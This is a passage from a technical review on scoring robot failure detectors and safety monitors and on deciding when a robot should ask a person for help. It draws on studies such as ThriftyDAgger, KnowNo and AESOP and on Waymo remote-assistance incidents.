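Because failed rollouts usually last longer than successful ones, a timer can score as well as a good detector. Suppose every success takes at most 300 steps and every failure runs to the limit of 500. A timer that goes off at step 301 would flag every failure and no successes. Its balanced accuracy would be 1.00 and its timestep-wise accuracy 0.70, which is higher than FIPER's, although it measures nothing about the robot. Researchers should include a timer in their comparisons, because a detector that can't beat it has probably learned only how long the task normally takes.

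A score can also rise during a rollout without any fault. For example, a model that predicts the robot's next state may do worse late in a task, when the robot touches things. If researchers introduce a disturbance a third of the way through and compare the scores before and after it, this normal rise looks like a detection. On the simulated lunar lander, one detector got 0.90 by this method, but only 0.54, barely better than guessing, when the researchers compared each disturbed step with the same step of an undisturbed flight from the same starting point.

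Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, used this stricter comparison to test a new idea. Detectors that score the error in predicting the next state s′ from the current state s and the action a have a weakness, because some transitions are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong. The new detector adds a second model that works backwards, from s′ and a to s, and compares the two:

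i = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a)

Here q_f is the probability the forward model gives to the transition, and q_r is the probability the backward model gives to it. If a transition is equally hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should cancel out. The detector's score is how far i is from its normal value at that step, averaged over the last 20 steps.

Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors in six simulated environments. They trained ten policies for each environment and treated each policy as one repetition of the experiment, because rollouts of the same policy are not independent. They set the strength of each disturbance by its measured effect on the recorded data, before they saw any detector's results. They also chose in advance the three comparisons they would use to test their main claims.

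The new detector came first with an average of 0.958, ahead of the best earlier method at 0.917. One planned comparison was with a version that used only the forward model, with the same training, calibration and averaging. The two did not differ significantly in the main score (p = 0.42), and the forward-only version did slightly better on a second measure and raised its alarms about two steps earlier. The backward model therefore added no measurable benefit, and Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version.

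Most of the improvement came from two ordinary changes. Averaging over 20 steps instead of using only the latest one raised the score by 0.040, and correcting for the normal value at each step raised it by 0.009. Including the robot's action added 0.010. In an early trial that used one policy and compared scores within the same run, including the action appeared to add 0.09.

The researchers also tested the detectors on undisturbed rollouts, labelling the later steps as anomalous although nothing had happened. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including the new one, appeared to detect something.

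The labels mark where the researchers introduced a disturbance, not whether the robot failed its task. Three of the four disturbances in the main comparison were edits to the recording after the run. The protocol would still be useful with outcome labels, but a successful rollout may end early and leave nothing to compare with a failing rollout's later steps, so each step of a failing rollout should be compared only with successes still running at that step.

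### Outcomes that an intervention hides

A detector's errors become harder to count once its alarms stop the robot, because the outcome of each stopped rollout stays unknown.

Researchers can avoid this by keeping the alarm from affecting the robot. In the surgical study, they ran the detectors on recordings of finished rollouts. The repeat flights in the drone experiments served the same purpose. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes running the same simulated scenarios once with the monitor and once without it. Comparing the runs shows which failures the monitor prevented and which interventions were unnecessary. For policies that choose actions partly at random, the two runs also need the same random seed, or many repetitions.

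Once the robot is in use, its owner has less information for scoring the detector. In the example with 1,000 attempts, the robot stops 378 times and finishes the other 622, of which about 4 or 5 fail. The owner sees a failure rate of 0.7% among finished attempts but can't tell which 45 of the stops were justified. If the alarms had been random, about 31 of the 622 would have failed. The owner can tell that the detector works only by knowing that about 5% of attempts would fail without it, and this figure may become outdated as soon as conditions change.

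When failure does little harm, the owner could let the robot continue after a random tenth of the alarms. Of about 38 ignored alarms, 4 or 5 would end in failure, which gives a rough estimate of the share of alarms that are real. This would be acceptable for a robot that handles mugs but not for one that works near people.

### Measuring the whole system

In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin and colleagues score the robot and its monitor together. They give every situation a safety value and a mission value, which says how well the robot is getting on with its job. They add up these values over the rest of the run and define three measures, each averaged over the situations that the robot may meet:

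safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

residual hazard = safety with a perfect model − safety with the monitor

availability cost = mission value without the monitor − mission value with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard that the model's errors cause without a monitor. Failures that even a perfect model couldn't prevent, such as when an aircraft is already pointing off the edge of the runway, don't count.

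The values can describe single outputs or whole runs, and the choice changes the results. Guerin and colleagues calculated the measures both ways in two of their experiments. One used the simulated car that meets a pedestrian, with 53 runs and twelve kinds of image fault. In the other, a drone that has lost its position has to pick an emergency landing site from a camera image.

| Experiment | What the score is based on | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
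|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Errors in each image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car | Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Landing drone | Each possible landing site | 0.805 | 0.195 | – |
| Landing drone | The site finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | – |

The car's monitor wrongly rejected only 6.5% of the images, but the car lost a lot of driving time because a single alarm stopped it for the rest of the run. The accident figures correspond to about eight accidents in the 53 runs without the monitor and four with it.

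A false alarm can be dangerous for the landing drone. If the monitor rejects every site, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, which may be over a road. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored by site, but about a third when scored by where the drone would have come down, and by that second measure it made the outcome worse for some images. False alarms don't reduce availability here because an emergency landing has no other mission.

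A study can use these names without measuring the whole system. Dario and colleagues use the same three measures for their runway monitors but count every badly placed box as a hazard, whether or not it would have affected the landing.

The measures don't determine how much lost availability a gain in safety is worth. In the example with 1,000 attempts, suppose all stops are equally bad and a stop always prevents the failure. The detector prevents about 45 failures with 378 stops, so it is worth using only if a failure is more than about eight times as bad as a stop. A failure is likely to be that bad if the robot could injure someone, but not if it could only drop a plastic cup.

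The value of an alarm also depends on the fallback. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested pausing the robot after each change during a rollout, as would happen with a flawless novelty detector. Pausing raised the success rates of four policies by 18.9 to 28.1 percentage points, to within a few points of their rates without any change. But it lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 15.7 points, so even perfectly timed alarms would have made the robot less reliable with that policy.

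## When a robot should ask a person for help

After an alarm, a robot can pause, slow down or bring in a person. Roboticists call it deferral when a robot passes a decision or control to someone. That person might approve one of several options, suggest a route or steer the robot for a while. This help takes the person's time, so engineers have to decide when the robot should ask.

A robot can ask for help when the situation is unfamiliar, when the task is likely to fail, or when a person's help is likely to improve the outcome. For example, a remote operator might be able to take over the gripper of an arm that loads a dishwasher. A new tablecloth is harmless, but the arm would ask for help if unfamiliarity were the trigger. Wet glasses are familiar, but the arm often drops them, so a failure predictor would go off. Calling the operator then makes sense only if the operator would drop them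 less often with the same gripper.

### Comparing the costs

Let p be the probability that the robot fails if it carries on alone, F the cost of a failure, h the share of failures that help prevents, and c the cost of asking. The expected loss without help is p × F, and help removes the share h of it. The robot should therefore ask if

p × F × h > c

In the earlier example with 1,000 attempts, about 12% of the alarms were real. Suppose that help prevents 80% of failures and that asking costs 1. If a failure costs 10, help saves 0.12 × 10 × 0.8 = 0.96 on average, which is less than the cost of asking, so the robot should carry on. If a failure costs 20, help saves 1.92 on average, so the robot should ask.

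| Failure cost | Expected benefit of asking after a 12% alarm | Decision | Lowest failure probability that justifies asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | Carry on | 25% |
| 10 | 0.96 | Carry on | 12.5% |
| 20 | 1.92 | Ask | 6.25% |
| 100 | 9.6 | Ask | 1.25% |
| 1,000 | 96 | Ask | 0.125% |

The last column, c / (F × h), shows that the costs should determine the alarm threshold. Many detectors instead use a fixed limit on false alarms, such as 5% of successful rollouts, regardless of what a failure costs or how good the help is. The dishwasher arm could use one failure predictor for all glasses and ask for help when the predicted chance of failure reaches 25% for plastic or 1.25% for crystal. The predictor would have to output a probability. A detector like FIPER outputs a score, so an engineer would first have to count how often each score comes before a failure.

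The share h depends on who answers. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, had people write help requests on a robot's behalf in a browser game with tasks such as connecting two robot parts. Other players tried to carry out the requests without being able to ask questions. Players who could see the relevant labels and control instructions succeeded 76.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% for players who got the same kind of request without this information. If these rates stand in for h and a failure counts as a loss of 15, asking at a 12% chance of failure avoids an expected loss of 1.37 with an informed helper, such as a technician, and 0.86 with an uninformed one, such as a passer-by. The robot should then ask the technician but not the passer-by.

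### What a failure forecast leaves out

Even a perfect forecast doesn't show whether a person can answer in time. A person may need several seconds to take in a scene and decide, and a drone flying at 2.5 m/s covers 12.5 m in five seconds. Asking works only if the robot can wait safely. A drone may be able to hover, and an arm can often hold still above the table.

A forecast also doesn't show whether anyone can undo the failure. Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, tested a system that asks for help only after an action has failed. Two robots had 25 minutes to collect six pieces of rubbish. If the arm couldn't find an object or pick it up, the language model that planned its actions could ask a remote operator to do it. The operator then described the result in a sentence, and the model updated its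 plan. This system made more progress than one without help and, with easy objects, did nearly as well as a person who steered the robots throughout. The gap was larger for paper waste, which the robot had trouble recognizing, and for an empty bottle, which tipped over easily.

When a failure is reversible, asking for help afterwards can be better than asking first. For the 12% alarm, suppose that asking has a loss of 1, a failure has a loss of 20, and help fails 20% of the time whether it comes before or after the attempt. Asking first then has an expected loss of 1 + 0.12 × 0.2 × 20 = 1.48. If the robot tries first, it needs help only 12% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.12 × (1 + 0.2 × 20) = 0.60, plus the time lost in failed attempts. The rule above recommends asking in this case because it compares asking now with never asking. Trying first doesn't suit a task where a glass could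 shatter, because help can't undo that failure.

A failure forecast omits harms that the cost function leaves out, because the cost function determines what counts as a failure. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. If the cost is 0 whenever a bowl ends up in the microwave, a failure predictor can correctly forecast success with the metal one. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes an electric aircraft that can locate its landing pad with high confidence, but the pad is on top of a burning building.

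### Asking about anything unfamiliar

Such omissions are a reason for a robot to ask for help whenever a situation is unfamiliar, even when it doesn't predict failure. A burning rooftop looks different from ordinary landing sites, so a novelty detector may flag it even if no engineer thought of fires. Failure predictors are also less reliable in unfamiliar conditions, as happened with the taxiing aircraft on the runway with yellow lines.

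The argument is stronger when failures are very costly. If a failure costs 1,000, the robot should carry on alone only if its failure probability is below 0.125%. To show this with 95% confidence, an engineer would need about 2,400 rollouts in similar conditions with no failures, and no such rollouts exist for a truly unfamiliar situation.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) builds this caution into a robot that learns by imitation and can hand over control. The robot asks for help in any sufficiently unfamiliar state, judged by how much several versions of its policy disagree about the next action. It uses its estimate of risk only in familiar states, because Hoque and colleagues trust the estimate only near the states the robot learned from. The risk is 1 minus the estimated chance of completing the task, with a discount for success that takes longer. This estimate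 lets the robot ask for help at familiar but difficult moments, such as threading a ring over a cylinder.

They tested this task in simulation and compared the full method with versions that had only one of the two triggers. Each version trained its own policy on the corrections it received when it asked for help.

| Robot asks when | Handovers per successful rollout | Success with a person available | Success alone |
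|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar or risky | 1.35 | 20 of 20 | 73 of 100 |
| Unfamiliar only | 1.39 | 18 of 20 | 49 of 100 |
| Risky only | 0.33 | 12 of 20 | 49 of 100 |

When a person was available, a robot that asked for help only in unfamiliar states did almost as well as one that also used its risk estimate. The robot that relied on its risk estimate alone seldom asked and failed in 8 of 20 attempts. This supports the precautionary argument, although the three robots had different policies and 20 attempts is a small sample.

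The main objection to asking about everything unfamiliar is that it overloads the people who have to answer. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on a supervisor as

burden = number of handovers × (time to switch + actions per handover)

On the ring task, SafeDAgger, an older method, needed 4.00 handovers and 19.5 human actions per successful rollout. ThriftyDAgger needed 1.35 handovers and 21.3 actions. If switching took no time, SafeDAgger would require slightly less human work. If each switch takes as long as ten actions, the total burden is equivalent to about 60 actions for SafeDAgger and 35 for ThriftyDAgger.

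Ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. On average, they had to step in 22.1 times with SafeDAgger, and the robots completed 3.0 tasks. With ThriftyDAgger, they stepped in 7.9 times and the robots completed 9.2 tasks. They also found 33.0 pairs of cards, compared with 17.7 with SafeDAgger. Overloading the supervisors probably explains only part of the difference, because ThriftyDAgger's policy was also much better on its own. It succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts, and SafeDAgger's policy succeeded in 24.

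ThriftyDAgger limits how often the robot asks for help. The user chooses a share of steps, 1% in the paper's experiments, and the method sets each threshold so that only that share of the states the robot has already visited exceed it. This keeps the supervisor's workload low in ordinary conditions, but the share doesn't depend on how much danger the robot is in. A policy that almost never failed would still ask at about 1% of its steps, and a change of conditions could push far more than 1% of them over a threshold.

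Asking for help just because a situation is unfamiliar makes most sense when such situations are rare, the robot can wait safely, and a failure would be disastrous. An air taxi may meet all three conditions, but a household robot does not, because it encounters new objects every day.

### A quick alarm and a slower check

A robot can also investigate an unfamiliar situation before asking a person for help. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues' system, AESOP, first uses a novelty detector that turns a description of the scene into an embedding and compares it with embeddings from ordinary operation. The detector runs 20 times a second on a small onboard computer. If the scene is unfamiliar, a large language model then determines whether the robot should continue or switch to a fallback, such as landing in a field.

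When GPT-4 reasoned step by step about text descriptions of air-taxi flights, it chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Suppose an air taxi meets 50 unfamiliar scenes, 10 of them dangerous. A trigger based on novelty alone would call a person 50 times. A second stage with GPT-4's error rates would pass on about 9 of the dangerous scenes and 4 of the harmless ones, so the person would get about 13 calls but would not be alerted to one dangerous scene. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious a failure would be.

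AESOP's planner allows for the time the slower check takes. While the drone flies normally, the planner keeps at least one escape route open. After an alarm, it plans routes to the fallback sites, all with the same first stretch, which lasts as long as the language model may take to answer. In practice the drone slows down and descends, so it can still reach every site when the answer arrives. In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP always reached the site that the language model chose. An earlier planner that ignored the delay reached it in 23% of cases, and one that began to plan only after detecting danger reached it in 15%.

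These simulations assumed the answer would take at most 1.5 seconds. When Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues timed the models over a network, GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning took 19 seconds on average and a smaller model took about 3 seconds. AESOP's guarantee holds only if the answer comes within a known time limit, and a person may take much longer or not respond at all.

If nobody answers a robot's request for help, one solution is for the robot to use a fallback. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey in a letter that if a truck requests help and nobody responds, it carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

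### Estimating whether help will work

Sometimes asking a person is sure to help because only they know the answer. The robot with two bowls can't learn from its cameras which one the user means. Ren and colleagues' method, KnowNo, has a language model list possible next actions and give its confidence in each. KnowNo then discards the options below a threshold and, if more than one remains, asks the user. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, it would ask if the confidences were 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one.

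Ren and colleagues set the threshold by applying conformal prediction, which FIPER also uses for its false-alarm limit, to 400 example situations with known answers. If the user asks for 85% success, the right option passes the threshold in at least 85% of new situations of the same kind. The robot then completes the task at least that often, if the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action. KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than simpler methods.

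The guarantee covers the success rate but not the number of questions. On a real arm that sorted toy food by a person's preferences, KnowNo had a target of 75% and completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help. It asked at least one question in 92% of the trials. In a test with kitchen tasks, replacing the language model with one that was worse at such multiple-choice questions left the success rate of the plans unchanged but raised the share of tasks with a question from 67% to 86%, which takes more of the user's time.

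In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to predict whether help would be useful. The robot explores unknown terrain and sometimes gets stuck. A remote operator can then place a waypoint, a target position on its map. The robot's alert policy, a network trained on 134 simulated missions, uses the robot's recent speed, its progress, the time since the last alert and a map of nearby obstacles. The network also learned to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much progress would follow an intervention.

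During training, the policy gains a point for each step on which the explored area grows and loses one otherwise. If it asks and the operator's waypoint leads to progress, it earns

reward = 1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is the increase in explored area. Even a tiny increase earns about 6 points, and the maximum is 11. A request costs a point if the intervention brings no progress, or if nobody helps and the robot moves on anyway. The reward subtracts nothing for the operator's time when progress follows, so the policy learns to avoid useless interruptions but not to weigh the cost of useful ones.

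It also credits help with all later progress, including progress the robot would have made alone. To check how much this matters, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations in simulation, with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help.

In a follow-up study, 20 people supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors while checking its photographs of objects. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions, one without alerts, one with a fixed rule and one with the learned policy. The fixed rule raised an alert if the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10.

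| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy did better on all four measures, and the differences were statistically significant. But the participants didn't trust the robot significantly more or find its alerts more useful. Most of them were novices, and the study covered only one kind of task.

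It is less clear how much of the gain comes from predicting the value of help. In simulation, a simple rule asked for help when the robot's predicted progress was low alone but not after help. This rule achieved nearly 60% of the learned policy's gain in explored area over the fixed rule. Another version of the learned policy predicted only how well the robot would do alone. Adding the prediction about help raised explored area from 224.5 to 232.0 m² with simulated expert operators, but only from 215.9 to 217.0 m² with simulated novices. All versions had learned from the outcomes of past interventions, so this isn't a clean comparison with a failure trigger.

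Help can also be useful after the rollout ends, because the robot can learn from it. The quadrotor in the forest improved this way when Ross and colleagues retrained it on the pilot's corrections. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied when an expert should take over to collect training examples. An expert who takes over too early demonstrates things the policy can already do, while one who takes over too late may miss part of the behaviour it needs to learn.

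In one experiment, a simulated arm had to open a drawer and place an object in it, but the object lay at an unfamiliar angle. The researchers retrained copies of the same policy on equal numbers of expert actions and varied only when the expert took over. The policy succeeded 42% of the time after training on immediate takeovers and 78% after training on takeovers at step 80.

TimelyDAgger starts with a novelty trigger, which hands control to a human expert when the policy's internal representation of the scene and instruction is too far from the patterns found in its training demonstrations. It then uses the expert's first actions to adjust the distance threshold. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the request came too late, and TimelyDAgger lowers the threshold. If the policy would have made nearly the same movements as the expert, the request came too early, and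 TimelyDAgger raises it.

Zhao and colleagues compared TimelyDAgger with three other ways of collecting expert data in 15 combinations of simulated task and policy. TimelyDAgger led to the highest success rate after retraining in 13 of them. A program acted as the expert, and the researchers assumed that it could finish the task from any takeover point. They simulated human-initiated takeovers with a rule that waited for a failure, so an attentive supervisor may do better than the comparison suggests.

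The cost rule can include such lessons by adding their value v:

p × F × h + v > c

For the 12% alarm with a failure cost of 10, the first term was 0.96, so asking would be justified if the robot learned something worth more than 0.04 from the help. The value of what it learns falls as the policy improves, and is zero for a robot that has stopped learning.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

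Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, employs remote agents to advise its cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They respond when a car sends a question rather than watching the cars continuously, and the car can reject their advice.

Waymo wrote in a letter to Senator Markey that a car may ask for more context even if it could confidently proceed, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. On an ordinary day, if the car usually doesn't have to wait and an agent is free, c in the cost rule is small, so asking can be worthwhile even when the probability of failure is low.

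On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation first. So many cars asked that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service in the area. The company had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment and said it was now revising them.

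The outage shows that c is higher when many other requests are already waiting. If all 3,000 cars asked at once, each of the 70 agents would have about 43 questions. At 20 seconds per answer, the last car would wait about 14 minutes. A novelty trigger is especially prone to such backlogs because one unusual event can affect a whole fleet at the same time.

A shared cause can also make the problem easier to solve, because knowing that the area had no power could have answered many of the questions. Waymo's software update gives the cars this information so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. That won't resolve every jam, because some of the stopped taxis were blocking others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that freeing them in the right order may be hard if remote assistance treats each car separately.

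A robot also needs a working connection to ask for help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks too, and warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could be in the way during an earthquake or fire. Waymo's letter says its cars can find a safe place to pull over if they lose contact.

Help can cause a failure if the person answers wrongly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes such a case in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car without passengers stopped in Austin for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked a remote agent whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody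 was hurt. Senator Markey's office wrote that the incident casts doubt on companies' claims that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

The share h in the cost rule can therefore be negative. If q is the probability of failure after asking, the rule becomes

(p − q) × F > c

Suppose a car handles 99.5% of its encounters with school buses correctly without help, while agents give a wrong answer 1% of the time and the car always follows their answers. Asking about every bus would then double its failures, even if the answers were instant and free.
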